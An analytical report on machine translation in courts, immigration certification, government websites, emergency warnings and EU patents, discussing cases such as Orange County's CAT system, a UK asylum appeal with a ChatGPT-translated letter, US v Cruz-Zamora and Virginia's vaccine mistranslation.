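3. Certified translators and interpreters, who had signed confidentiality agreements, scored each translation and recorded its errors.
4. The technical team used their comments to correct grammar and improve the handling of long documents. A 300-page handbook, which the court had included as a test, had come out with inconsistencies.
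5. The court put a disclaimer on the translated documents.

A court can score translations to measure how good its system is, but scoring protects readers only if someone also corrects the text before release. The published accounts are vague about who makes those corrections and when.

Between October 2024 and April 2025, the reviewers checked 113 sections. The table also includes BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one.

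| | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| No changes needed | 80% | 57% |
| Minor corrections needed | 17% | 39% |
| Major errors | 3% | 4% |
| BLEU score | 66.21 | 63.71 |

The BLEU scores are less than three points apart, but reviewers wanted to change more than twice as many of the Vietnamese sections. A court that relied on BLEU alone would have thought the two languages almost equally ready. Major errors matter more for safety, but if 113 is the total for both languages, only about four sections had them, which is too few to tell whether the Vietnamese translations are more dangerous than the Spanish ones. The court also has not published its definition of "major."

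These figures may also describe a system that the court has since replaced. In the early accounts, CAT runs on Microsoft's Azure translator. It ran on a large language model by September 2025, when Sanchez and Howard (2025), the court's chief operations officer and chief information officer, presented *Court Application for Translation (CAT)* to court interpreter coordinators in Arizona. They reported two comparisons with Azure in Spanish. In one, a language model scored 400 translated items against official translations, and gave the new system 3.85 out of 5 and Azure 3.58. In the other, a certified translator who did not know which system was which gave the new system 3.75 and Azure 2.80.

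The translator's scale, which ran from "incoherent" to "fluent and natural", measured the fluency of the Spanish rather than its accuracy, so a natural sentence with the wrong date could score 5. Sanchez and Howard gave no equivalent results for Vietnamese.

### From brochures to child protection reports

The next documents, reports in dependency cases, were far more serious. In these cases, a court decides what should happen to children whose parents may have abused or neglected them. The reports often exceed 100 pages, and interpreters had been spending three to four hours translating each one aloud.

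The court planned to start in mid-September 2025 with one courtroom and one kind of report. After what Sanchez and Howard call an "interpreter crisis", it instead introduced the system on 21 August in every dependency courtroom, for all reports.

Sanchez and Howard describe tests on sample reports, a disclaimer, and staff training, but not a step in which a translator approves each report before a parent reads it. The court may have such a step. If it doesn't, it is departing from the advice in Spulak's guide that a professional legal translator must review any machine-translated court filing.

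If a translator spent two minutes comparing each translated page with the English, reviewing a 100-page report would take three hours and 20 minutes, about as long as the interpreter used to spend translating it aloud. The court would save almost no staff time, although the parent would gain a written copy to keep.

The court could reasonably have decided that an unchecked report was better than a postponed hearing, since a postponement can keep a parent and child apart for more weeks. But then it should find out how often the translations are wrong. A translator could check ten pages of each report in about 20 minutes, starting with the allegations and recommendations, and the court could publish the results.

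The Orange County court has not so far published an error rate for the reports, the number it has translated, the hours reviewers spend or the money it has saved. Runyon quotes a court official on "a reduction in translation expenditures" and faster turnaround. The National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation* and the State Justice Institute's *Navigating AI in Court Translation* repeat the claim of savings, also without giving amounts. The institute, which funded Spulak's guide, adds that accuracy has improved. Another court deciding whether to copy Orange County could not work out from these sources what a safe translation costs.

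### A hearing date in a notice about parking

Both the guide and Orange County's original plan assume that the type of document predicts how much harm a mistake could do. That assumption would fail for an invented notice such as "The north car park is closed. For your hearing on 03/05/2027, please use the garage on Elm Street." A clerk would probably classify this as directions, which Spulak lets software translate without a person, but a mistake in the date could cause someone to miss their hearing.

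In the United States, a hearing date written as 3/5 means 5 March. Spanish and Vietnamese speakers usually put the day first, so many of them would read it as 3 May. The software could copy the digits unchanged, and a reviewer who compared them with the English would find no difference, but anyone who misread the date would arrive more than eight weeks late. According to Spulak, the likely consequences of missing a hearing are arrest or losing the case by default.

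The court's quality measures would not help either if the software did change the date. BLEU compares single words and runs of two, three and four words with those in a human translation. A 200-word notice that matched the human translation except for one wrong number in the middle would score about 98.7 out of 100.

Harm depends more on whether someone will act on a mistranslated sentence, and whether anything is likely to reveal the mistake first, than on how important the document is. A parent in a dependency case usually has a lawyer, and will have an interpreter at the hearing if the court can find one, so an odd statement on page 60 may come up in conversation. A parking notice goes to someone's home, where there may be nobody to ask, so in that respect a mistake in the notice is more dangerous.

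The sources partly reflect this. Spulak's warning about directions to a courtroom is about an answer's content, not its type. In its protocol, the Judicial Council accepts that a document can contain vital information without being vital as a whole, but it uses this to save money by translating only the vital part.

A court could keep its categories and add a rule requiring review of any text that contains a date, a deadline, a sum of money or a place to appear, whatever the document type. Staff can spot these in the English. For dates, an even better solution is to have a translator approve the standard wording once, then insert the date from the court's own records as "Friday, March 5, 2027", with the day and month in the reader's language. The weekday gives the reader a second way to check the date. Printing the English alongside, as California already does on its summons forms, lets a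 clerk or a relative compare the two. If the date never passes through the translation software, the rest of the parking notice can go out unreviewed at little risk.

This approach works much less well for a dependency report. "The mother did not leave the child alone" could appear on any page, and if the translation dropped the "not", a defence would become an accusation. A search for negations would flag a large share of the report and still miss a mistranslated verb. The document type is a good guide to risk here because almost any sentence could matter to the parent, but it works poorly for notices that look harmless, where a single line can carry all the risk.

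## Certified translations of evidence and immigration documents

Courts and immigration offices also receive translated documents from the people whose cases they decide, such as a birth certificate with a visa application or a witness's letter in an asylum appeal. The official usually can't read the original, and whoever submits the translation wants a particular outcome, so a mistranslation may be deliberate. Most of these institutions ask for a translator's certificate, a short statement in which someone vouches for the translation, instead of having their own translator check it.

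The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *Submission and adjudication of benefit requests* (8 CFR 103.2(b)(3)), requires a full English translation of any foreign-language document submitted to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). The translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate, and that they are competent to translate from that language into English. The rule doesn't mention a licence, an exam or membership of a profession, so a bilingual friend can sign. According to MIT's advice page *Translations*, applicants may even translate their own documents if someone else who understands both versions certifies the translation.

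The Justice Department's immigration courts have a separate rule, *Translation of documents* (1994) in the Code of Federal Regulations, under which the translator signs that the translation is "true and accurate to the best of the translator's abilities". This gives a poor translator an excuse, since their best may well be a bad translation. But it is also the only wording here that concerns effort, since a competent translator who skims a machine draft has not done their best, even if the draft is right.

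Home Office minister Tapp (2026) told Parliament in *Visas* that the UK's Immigration Rules require the original document and a full translation that the decision maker can independently verify. In practice, according to *AI vs Home Office approved Translations*, a solicitor's article for Clarkslegal, the translation must come with a confirmation of its accuracy, the date, and the translator's full name, signature and contact details. The University of Westminster's *Translation guidelines* for students give the same list for applications from abroad, and add that a translation good enough for a first visa may not be acceptable for an extension from inside the UK. Birmingham City University's *Translated documents* describes a stricter requirement, that a professional translator or translation company must do the work and, for applications made in the UK, must state its credentials.

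The professional bodies have their own minimum wording, which CIOL's *Guidance on Certified Translations* sets out. CIOL is the Chartered Institute of Linguists.

| | USCIS | US immigration courts | UK Home Office | UK professional bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | complete and accurate | true and accurate, to the best of the translator's abilities | accurate | true and accurate |
| Competence | translator certifies it | translator certifies it | credentials, if applying inside the UK | not in the minimum wording |
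| Signature | not mentioned | required | required | not in the minimum wording |
| Date and contact details | not mentioned | not mentioned | required | recommended |
| Use of software | not mentioned | not mentioned | no clear guidance | not in the minimum wording |

The American rules require signers to make claims about themselves, while the British rules help officials find the signer. "Verify" in the British rule therefore means only confirming that the translator exists and stands by the text, which an official can do by phone. Confirming that the translation is correct would require a second translator.

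### Whether a machine may write the draft

None of these requirements forbids a machine draft. The US rules do not cover how the translator produced the text, and Clarkslegal finds little clear legislation or Home Office guidance on the point. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in EOIR Proceedings* (Owen, 2025), a policy memo from the acting director of the US immigration courts, does not ban generative AI or require anyone to disclose its use, although individual judges may set their own rules. The memo is mostly about invented legal citations and does not mention translation.

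The American rules do exclude raw machine output that no competent person has certified. ChatGPT can't certify a translation, and a person who doesn't read Arabic can't honestly claim to be competent to translate from it. But someone who reads both languages can sign after careful post-editing or after a glance, and if the translation is accurate, the certificate will be true either way.

Spain is stricter about who can certify a translation. Its foreign ministry appoints sworn translators, and Spanish authorities generally expect one of them to sign and stamp the translation of a foreign document. This excludes bilingual friends and gives translators a reason to be careful, since they could lose their appointment. But the requirement only controls who signs, and does not show how a translator with many documents and a tight deadline produced each translation.

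### The last sentence of YR's letter

On 5 October 2026, the First-tier Tribunal, which hears immigration and asylum appeals in the UK, decided AA's appeal against the refusal of a protection claim. *AA v SOSHD*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), quotes the decision's passages about translation. A witness known as YR had written a letter saying that he and AA had taken part in political activities together in Egypt and that AA was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood.

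Judge CJ Williams first asked YR how he had drafted the letter. YR answered that he had written it with someone's help and that his daughter had then translated it into English. The judge then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it "to a formal affidavit format, or with notarization language, or more neutral wording". Chatbots often end replies with such offers. When asked directly about AI, YR said instead that he had written the letter himself in Arabic, that ChatGPT had translated it, and that his daughter had compared the two versions to make sure the meaning was the same.

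Both the bilingual reader and the solicitors who filed the letter missed the sentence. The judge called it "unfortunate" that the tribunal had to be the one to notice. The solicitors had less excuse, because nobody needs Arabic to see that the sentence doesn't belong. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), a case about false citations, the Upper Tribunal had already reminded representatives of their duty to present accurate legal arguments.

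It is harder to tell from the slip how carefully the daughter checked the translation. If she had compared the English with the Arabic sentence by sentence, she would presumably have found an English sentence with no Arabic counterpart. But she may have checked the body of the letter carefully and assumed that her father would delete the last line. The stray offer of help was not a mistranslation and could not have misled anyone about what happened in Egypt.

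The offer of "more neutral wording" also raises the possibility that ChatGPT was redrafting as well as translating. It might have chosen "distinguished" to suit a letter of support when the Arabic was plainer, though nothing in the quoted passages suggests that this happened. Such a change would have mattered because Mr Lack, who challenged YR's evidence, argued that the evidence went beyond what AA had said about his own involvement, and a translation that exaggerated one adjective could create that kind of discrepancy.

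Nobody pursued this, and Mr Lack did not suggest that the letter deserved less weight because of the translation, given that AI had produced it "and there was some human involvement". The case therefore doesn't establish whether a relative's check is good enough, and First-tier decisions do not bind later tribunals. The judge also regretted that YR, who was going to give evidence in person, had not made a witness statement with a statement of truth.

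A letter from the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association (ILPA, 2023) quotes the procedure for formal statements in a foreign language from the tribunal's 2022 practice direction. The party had to file the original with the translation, and the translator had to sign the original and certify that the translation was accurate. The obvious person to certify a statement like YR's would have been his daughter, and someone would have had to tell her that she was certifying every sentence, including the last. A new practice direction replaced all the earlier ones on 1 November 2024, according to EIN's *Significant changes in new First-tier Tribunal (Immigration and Asylum Chamber) practice direction* (2024).

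A missing certificate can count against a party. In another Egyptian case, recounted in the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-002531*, the first judge noted that no translator had confirmed the accuracy of the appellant's documents. The judge also gave no weight to a letter of support whose author did not attend and which the appellant himself had said was partly wrong. In AA's case, YR did attend, which probably helped the case more than a certificate would have.

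Questioning has limits too. Doughty Street Chambers' *38 UK cases involving hallucinations* describes a 2026 family case, *M v F*, in which a witness had used AI to help create a statement. Although lawyers asked detailed questions about this, the judge could not work out exactly how AI had been used and was careful about how much weight to give the evidence. In AA's case, the judge had a clue to start from, a line that YR had not deleted. Without it, YR's first answer, that his daughter had translated the letter, would probably have stood.

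### "Can I find the car?"

Someone who knew both languages read YR's letter before it reached the tribunal, but in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the federal district court in Kansas had to judge machine translation that nobody had reviewed.

At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car on Interstate 70 because its registration was suspended. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered. Wolting learned that Cruz-Zamora came from El Paso, was on his way to see an uncle and had $7,700 in cash in the car.

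Wolting recalled that he then typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". He pointed two fingers at his eyes and then at the car. He testified that Cruz-Zamora replied "yeah, yeah go" and told Wolting not to steal his money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

American police may search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, but the government has to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". Google Translate translated "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", but "buscar" means to look for something. A Spanish-speaking officer would more likely use "registrar" or "revisar". Putting the Spanish back through Google Translate produced "Can I find the car". Back-translation like this lets someone who can't read the target language compare the result with what they meant. Wolting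 could have tried it at the roadside in a few seconds.

Two professional interpreters testified. Johana Garcia, who had translated the audio from the trooper's in-car camera, said that she might use Google Translate as a tool but never for a whole conversation. She also said that a Spanish speaker would not ask to search a car in those words. Sara Gardner counted nine times in the recording when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. At one point he seemed to read a question back as "Do you have a driver for the license?" Gardner accepted that he could often have guessed what Wolting meant, but did not think he had understood the questions.

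The court's biggest difficulty was that nobody had saved what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen, so "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" is a reconstruction. On the camera recording, Cruz-Zamora says something about looking for "it" in front of the car, asks what Wolting means, and tells him that he doesn't understand. After the sound of typing, he says, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes," but the court could not tell what he was agreeing to.

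The court held that the government had not proved consent, and it excluded the drugs from evidence. Cruz-Zamora testified that he did not know he could refuse, and consent depends on that. He does seem to have understood that the trooper was about to go through his things, since the trooper had pointed at the car and Cruz-Zamora asked him not to steal his money. But he could have said the same thing if he thought the trooper was giving him an order.

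The government also argued that Wolting had relied on Google in good faith. It pointed out that someone who speaks no Spanish cannot tell whether a human interpreter is accurate either. The court replied that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal, especially when better options existed. Spulak's guide for state courts makes a similar distinction between simple questions and legal ones.

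Other courts have not all agreed. In *Salas Antuna*, a 2017 Texas case that the Kansas court discusses, an officer used nearly the same Spanish phrase and the judge accepted his reliance on Google. However, that driver had opened the boot after the officer also asked in English. *Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*, a legal blog post, reports a 2021 case in which a federal court in Pennsylvania found that the government had not proved a driver's consent through Google Translate, but upheld the search on another ground.

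The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), on an interpreter's blog, describes a second Pennsylvania case from 2021, in which a trooper and a driver named Carmenates passed a phone back and forth. One of the driver's answers was translated as "see a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper had professionally translated Spanish consent forms in his vehicle but did not use them. The state's Superior Court upheld the exclusion of the evidence. When police repeatedly ask a question in the same words, an approved translation on a card is better than live translation.

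A court can review a translation thoroughly after the fact. In Kansas, two interpreters and a federal judge spent part of a hearing on four words of Spanish. But the hearing came almost eight months after the stop, and only because Wolting had found something in the car. A driver who misunderstands the same question and has nothing in the car has no evidence to exclude and little reason to go to court.

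### What an official can do with a signature

The Kansas court could have given a better answer to the government's point about interpreters. Wolting could not have checked an interpreter's Spanish, but an interpreter could have heard "¿Cómo?" and rephrased the question, and could later have told the court which words they used. Google Translate might have chosen a better verb than a tired interpreter, but the court would have had no translator to question.

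A certificate gives an institution a person it can question or hold responsible. An official can phone the signer, a lawyer can cross-examine them, and a professional body can discipline them if they are a member. Clarkslegal argues that what matters to the Home Office is "not necessarily accuracy, but accountability", since software cannot sign a declaration or accept liability. The certificate also provides a limited record of who took responsibility for the text and, in Britain, on what date.

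Under the USCIS regulation, applicants certify under penalty of perjury that all the evidence they submit, including translations, is true and correct. But an applicant may be able to read only the original, and the officer reads only the English, so the translator may be the only person who can compare them. If the translator is a friend with no insurance or professional membership, a careless mistake may lead to a visa denial for the applicant but no consequences for the friend.

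The certificate also doesn't help an officer tell careful work from careless work. USCIS requires the same assurance with every translation, so a translator who spent thirty seconds on a document will provide it just as one who spent an hour will. A missing certificate is more informative, because it suggests that the applicant didn't know the rules or couldn't find anyone to sign. Signing may make some people more careful, but an agency would have to recheck a sample of certified translations to find out how many.

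The certificate would be more useful if the signer also stated whether software produced the draft and whether they compared every sentence with the original. YR's daughter could have answered both questions. People could still lie, but these are specific claims about what someone did, so a judge can test them with specific questions.

### Birth certificates and bank statements

Clarkslegal objects mainly to the cost. It argues that AI tools can now translate routine immigration documents within minutes, often more consistently than an inexperienced human. A translator may only check and sign the output, sometimes without the customer knowing. Migrants who already face heavy fees then pay the full price of a translation for what is really "legal acceptability".

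The article cites no accuracy tests or prices, and it also raises concerns about personal data in web-based tools and about translators' livelihoods. Still, the complaint seems right for many documents. A birth certificate contains perhaps a dozen facts, and most of them also appear in the passport or on the application form. Suppose an Iranian certificate gives the date of birth as 15 Khordad 1370, which is 5 June 1991. If the software converts the date wrongly, an officer who can't read Persian can still see that it doesn't match the passport. YR's letter could not be checked this way, because nobody else had written down what YR remembered.

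Preventing fraud is a better reason to require certification than catching errors. Even in a routine document like a bank statement, an applicant who has to prove a steady income could translate the text with ChatGPT and then change "loan" to "salary". The officer would see a plausible label and figures that match the original. Requiring an independent signer makes this harder, which is presumably why MIT tells applicants not to certify their own translations.

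The Home Office could remove both the fee and the temptation by translating routine documents itself, directly from the originals. It has little basis for objecting to AI on principle. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found that the Home Office uses generative AI tools in every asylum decision, and that the department's own experts checked just 0.3% of the case summaries generated between April and July. Officials could ask for a certified translation only when a decision depended on the wording. According to Tapp, entry clearance managers may already write to applicants to request a translation of a relevant document.

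Under that arrangement, a mistranslation would be the government's mistake, and the applicant might never learn of it. Before refusing an applicant because of a machine-translated sentence, an officer would have to send them the sentence alongside the original and give them time to respond.

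## Government agencies translating public information

A mistranslated sentence on a government website can mislead everyone who reads the page in that language, while an error in a translated birth certificate affects only one application. No translator signs the page, so readers can't tell who translated it or whether anyone checked it. For years the US government advised agencies to have a qualified person review machine translations before publishing them. In July 2025 the Attorney General suspended the website that carried this advice and encouraged agencies to consider AI translation, without mentioning review.

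### Federal advice before 2025

Executive Order 13166, which President Clinton signed in August 2000, directed federal agencies to improve access to their services for people with limited English proficiency. In *Common Language Access Questions* (2011), its guidance for agencies, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division "strongly discouraged" machine translation on websites "even if a disclaimer is added". It told any agency that used translation software anyway to have a qualified language professional review the result before posting it, to make sure it conveyed the right message.

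The division had good reason to distrust disclaimers. Readers who are warned that a page may contain errors still don't know which sentence is wrong, and those who can't read the English original have no way to find out.

The division also advised agencies to have a second, independent translator occasionally check the first one's work, and to use audits and comments from the community. An agency that followed this advice, which has no equivalent in the hospital clause, would have learned something about how many errors its translators and reviewers were missing.

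In December 2021 the Title VI Interagency Working Group published *Improving Access to Public Websites and Digital Services*, a guide to multilingual websites. The guide lists the use of an automated service instead of a qualified translator among "signs of possible trouble". It advises organisations that use machine translation to have a human translator proofread all content containing vital information before they post it. The 2011 guidance had defined a document as vital if the law requires it or if people need its information to use an agency's services, as with application forms, hearing notices and letters cutting off a benefit.

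"Proofread" is as vague as "reviewed" in the hospital clause, and the advice was not binding. According to a notice on the guide's first page, the committee did not intend "to suggest legal requirements".

Many government websites use a widget, a small program that translates a page after the visitor picks a language. According to the guide, the translated text isn't stored on the website, so a search in Spanish won't find it, and the software may skip menus, tables and words inside images. Using a widget also makes the committee's main recommendation almost impossible to follow, because nobody can proofread a translation before posting it if the software produces it only when a visitor asks. A translator could check today's translation, but the wording may change when the agency edits the English or the company updates its software. To publish a reviewed translation, the agency would have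 to save the output as a separate page and have a translator correct it.

A third document, *Introduction to translation technology*, appeared on Digital.gov, the government's advice site for people who build federal websites. It extends the recommendation from vital information to everything: "All translations should be checked by a competent human translator."

Agencies were much less strict in practice. Public Health Post's *Vaccinations Lost in Translation* describes a study of 52 government COVID-19 websites. Only 27 had professional translations of information about getting vaccinated, while 17 used machine translation and eight had no translation.

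### What changed in 2025

On 1 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. It revoked the 2000 order and directed the Attorney General to replace the guidance based on it (Department of Justice notice, April 2025). Attorney General Pamela Bondi set out the details in a 14 July memorandum to all federal agencies, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Department of Justice, 2025).

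Bondi announced that the department would rescind its language guidance to organisations that receive federal money and suspend LEP.gov, which hosted the 2011 guidance and the 2021 guide. Spulak had cited both documents in the guide for state courts a few months earlier, linking to permanent copies because federal web pages were already changing quickly.

The memorandum encourages other agencies to consider which programmes might serve the public better in English alone, and to spend any savings on teaching English. However, it does not require them to stop translating, and it lets agency heads decide what their work requires.

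The memorandum's only advice on AI is a sentence encouraging agencies to follow the department's approach of "considering responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation". Bondi does not define "responsible". In a separate recommendation, she writes that agencies should translate "mission critical" information accurately and add a note that the English version is authoritative. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) points out that the memorandum never mentions human involvement, although the government's own guide on translation technology recommends it.

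A cautious official could read "accurately" as a reason to hire a reviewer, since an agency that publishes unchecked output doesn't know whether it is accurate. But an official could skip the review without ignoring anything in the memorandum. The note about English has the same weakness as the disclaimers the department discouraged in 2011. It makes the authoritative version the one these readers can't read, so if the Spanish page gives the wrong deadline, they may suffer the consequences.

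The earlier advice wasn't binding either, so no federal agency lost a legal duty to review its web pages. But officials who want money for translators can make a better case if they have a Justice Department document to cite. The D.C. Office of Human Rights (2023) relied on the 2021 guide when it told city agencies in Washington to have qualified translators review machine translations. The November 2025 edition of the office's guidance still cites the guide, four months after the Justice Department suspended the website.

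State and local bodies that receive federal money keep their own language duties, according to the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*. A state health department, for example, must still follow the binding health rule on reviewing machine translation. But the memorandum affects these bodies indirectly, because it withdraws the guidance that explained their duties and directs federal agencies to stop relying on rules against disparate impact. The Treasury has since rescinded its 2005 guidance to the organisations it funds, effective 4 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Dumps English Learner Protections*.

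The best argument for encouraging machine translation is that the alternative is often no translation. According to an opinion article in FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that draws on experience inside a federal agency, some offices choose between machine translation that nobody has evaluated and documents that are translated too late or not at all. Unreviewed output could well be an improvement for those offices. But the memorandum does not distinguish them from offices that now pay translators, where the same encouragement could mean replacing reviewed text with unreviewed text.

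Bondi promised new guidance within 180 days, by 10 January 2026, but it came ten months late, on 12 November. Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only* (2026) quotes the guidance's central instruction, as reported by the *Washington Sun*: "Agencies should strive to operate solely in English." The public has until 11 January 2027 to comment (Williams, 2026, *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language*).

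If agencies follow that instruction, they will have fewer translations to review, but people will still translate government information with their web browsers, as patients can with a phone app. Agencies can reduce the risk by writing English that is hard to mistranslate.

### "The vaccine is not necessary"

The earlier advice did little by itself, as Virginia's health department shows. In January 2021, almost ten years after the Justice Department discouraged unreviewed machine translation, the state's COVID-19 FAQ page read "the vaccine is not required" in English. The Spanish version, from Google Translate, read "la vacuna no es necesaria", the vaccine is not necessary, as WAVY's *Translation on Virginia Department of Health's website told Spanish readers they didn't* reports. Medscape's *Lost in Translation* (2021) describes the same problem but gives the English as "will not be required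 for Virginians" and the key Spanish words as "no sera necesario", translated by a widget at the top of the page.

The English word "required" can mean that something is legally mandatory or that a person needs it. The department meant the first. "Obligatoria" would have made this clear, but "necesaria" allows the second meaning, so a reader could conclude that healthy people don't need the vaccine.

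The department at first defended the wording. Its communications director, Maria Reppas, told a local television station that many Spanish speakers "do read this form as it was intended", to mean that nobody would force them to be vaccinated. Her defense had some merit, because "necesaria" is an ordinary translation of "required", and a translator comparing the two sentences word by word might have approved it. To see the problem, a reviewer had to consider what someone deciding whether to get vaccinated would do after reading the sentence.

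An official who spoke no Spanish could also have found the error by translating the Spanish back into English. The result would probably have been "the vaccine is not necessary", which no health department would have wanted to publish in January 2021. A clearer English original, such as "No law will force you to get the vaccine, but we recommend it", would have helped too.

Accounts differ on who noticed the error. According to a summary in KFF Health News' *Spanish Translation On Virginia Website Says Vaccine 'Not Necessary'*, the *Virginian-Pilot* broke the story after a member of the state's vaccination advisory workgroup raised concerns. Medscape reports that students at George Mason University noticed it and told their professor, who told the department. Both accounts could be true, but in neither did the department's own staff find the problem.

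Medscape reports that the department fixed the phrase quickly once it knew about the error. By then the sentence had been on the page for nearly a month, according to Graham's *Carroll Foy announces proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community*, an article about a candidate for governor who had taken up the issue. None of these accounts estimates how many people read the sentence or put off a vaccination because of it.

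The Virginia Department of Health was improving other language services at the time. On 23 January it announced, in *VDH Enhances Spanish and Other Additional Language Services on the ASK-VDH-3 Hotline* (2021), that its hotline had a Spanish greeting and could connect callers to interpreters through a translation service covering 200 languages. The hotline helps people who have questions, but someone who has just read that the vaccine isn't necessary may see no reason to call.

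The department corrected one sentence, then published a new vaccine registration site that also used Google Translate for Spanish. A journalist discovered this the following month, as Graham reports in *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19 page again*.

Paying people to translate might not have solved this. MultiLingual's *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap* quotes the *Virginian-Pilot*'s finding that the department's main sources of translation besides Google Translate were three marketing agencies that didn't list translation among their services. The 2011 guidance recommended a contract that requires the supplier to show it has qualified translators and a process for checking quality, such as having several linguists review each translation before delivery.

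### A warning that is useless after fifteen minutes

Virginia had time to check its page, because a short FAQ takes a translator perhaps an hour and a vaccination campaign lasts for months. An agency issuing a tornado warning has far less time.

Suppose a forecaster issues this warning at 4:30 p.m.: "Tornado warning for Mobile County until 4:45 p.m. Go to a basement or an inside room on the lowest floor now." Software translates it within seconds. If an on-call translator then needs six minutes to open the message, compare it with the English and approve it, the translation goes out nine minutes before the warning expires. A tornado moving at 40 miles an hour travels four miles in those six minutes, and people along that stretch who rely on the translation get it too late.

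Review delays every warning but helps only when the reviewer catches a mistake. If one raw translation in 50 were dangerously wrong and the reviewer caught every such error, a review requirement would correct one warning and delay the other 49 without benefit. The case for review would be stronger if the software were much worse, or if its errors sent people outdoors. An agency therefore needs to measure the error rate in each language before a storm to decide whether to require review.

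Checking the translation afterwards, as HHS allows in medical emergencies, doesn't work here either, because a tornado will have passed by the time a translator finds a mistake in the warning.

The National Weather Service, the federal agency that issues these warnings, faces this problem on a large scale. Its forecasters translated into Spanish by hand for decades, then helped to train software from Lilt, an AI translation company, on weather vocabulary. In 2023 the agency announced that it would use the software to translate forecasts and warnings. In April 2025 it paused the translations because its contract with Lilt had lapsed, and it restored the contract later that month. When forecasters train a system in quiet weather, they do some of the reviewers' work in advance. But if that work is kept in a supplier's product, a lapsed contract can interrupt its use.

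### Approving the wording in advance

Tornado warnings use nearly the same wording every time. An agency can therefore have translators approve the standard sentences before the storm season, leaving gaps for the place and time. When a forecaster issues a warning, a computer fills the gaps and sends the warning in every language at once. Nobody reviews the message during the emergency because translators have already approved everything except the place and time, which come from the forecaster's data.

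Translators would start with the terms "watch" and "warning". In American English, a tornado "watch" means conditions could produce a tornado, while a "warning" means someone has seen one or radar shows one. Readers need to know which is more urgent, and a literal translation may not make that clear. "Aviso", a common Spanish translation of "warning", is also an everyday word for a notice. Before approving the translated message, the agency could show it to Spanish speakers and ask what they would do. The 2021 guide recommends this kind of test for websites. Staff watch as readers with limited English try to complete real tasks.

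The blanks in a template also need testing. In Spanish, "until 4:45" is "hasta las 4:45", but "until 1:15" is "hasta la 1:15", because one o'clock is singular. Using "las" for both would be a harmless mistake, but a translator who saw only the blank template would not notice it, and in other languages a place name or number may change the words around it in more confusing ways. Reviewers should read completed examples, including awkward ones such as a warning that runs past midnight or covers two counties. Place names can stay untranslated, so that software doesn't treat the city name "Mobile" as an adjective.

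The work is manageable. If two translators each spent 15 minutes on each of 40 sentences in five languages, it would take 100 hours. The agency could then use the sentences in thousands of warnings, but it would also repeat any mistake thousands of times. Templates should therefore have a second translator and a subject expert, as the blank forms of California's courts do.

The 2011 guidance already contained parts of this idea. The Civil Rights Division encouraged agencies to share translations, standardise federal terminology and collect community feedback on material for mass distribution. It also expected translation contractors to explain how they would use translation memory. An agency that owned the stored translations could keep using them after a contract ended.

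Templates can't prevent every error. If the forecaster selects the wrong county, the alert will name the wrong county in every language. Templates also can't cover a message that nobody expected, such as "The tornado has crossed the highway and is heading for the fairground." Software would have to translate that sentence. An approved list of terms helps only if the software follows it, and some systems do so far more reliably than others.

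For such messages, the agency could immediately send the approved instruction to take shelter, followed by the machine-translated detail, labelled as unchecked. This is more useful than a general disclaimer because readers know which sentence nobody has checked. Even if the software mistranslates "fairground", they still have a reliable instruction to go indoors.

After the storm, translators could check the machine-translated details against the English and add common sentences to the approved set. To do this, they would need a record of what the agency sent. The FedScoop article describes teams that could not properly evaluate a system because the government didn't give them data from its actual use. An agency that buys translation software can avoid this by requiring the supplier to save every message and its translation.

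Templates could help most in languages that software translates badly, such as Maasai, where reviewing the output would mean translating it again. A competent translator can write 40 template sentences by hand in any language in a few days, and agencies can then send them out as quickly as the English versions.

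## European patents: a human translation requirement with an end date

Unlike the US hospital clause, EU patent law sets an end date for its human translation requirement. Since 2023, anyone who wants a single patent for much of the EU has had to supply a translation that software is not supposed to produce. A committee is due to assess in 2029 whether machine translation is good enough to make this unnecessary, and the requirement expires in 2035 whatever the committee finds.

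The European Patent Office (EPO) examines applications in English, French or German and grants patents for up to 39 countries. Owners used to have to validate a granted patent country by country, often with a translation into each country's language. Since 1 June 2023 they have been able to request "unitary effect" instead, which covers 18 EU states. The EPO's *Operation of the Unitary Patent system* (2025) puts the cost of a unitary patent over ten years at €7,388, compared with €10,767 for a traditional patent in four countries. Almost all the saving is in external costs, which include translation.

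### Which text counts

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1260/2012* (2012) sets the language rules. If a patent on a valve is in English, the EPO publishes all of it in English, with French and German translations of the claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent covers. A manufacturer in Lithuania can read it in Lithuanian with Patent Translate, the EPO's free online software. Under the regulation, machine translations are for information only and have no legal effect.

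If the owner accuses the manufacturer of infringing the patent, the manufacturer can demand a full translation at the owner's expense, in a language of either the country where the alleged infringement took place or the country where the manufacturer is based. A court hearing the dispute can also ask for a translation into its own language. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph before a regulation's articles), such translations "should not be carried out by automated means".

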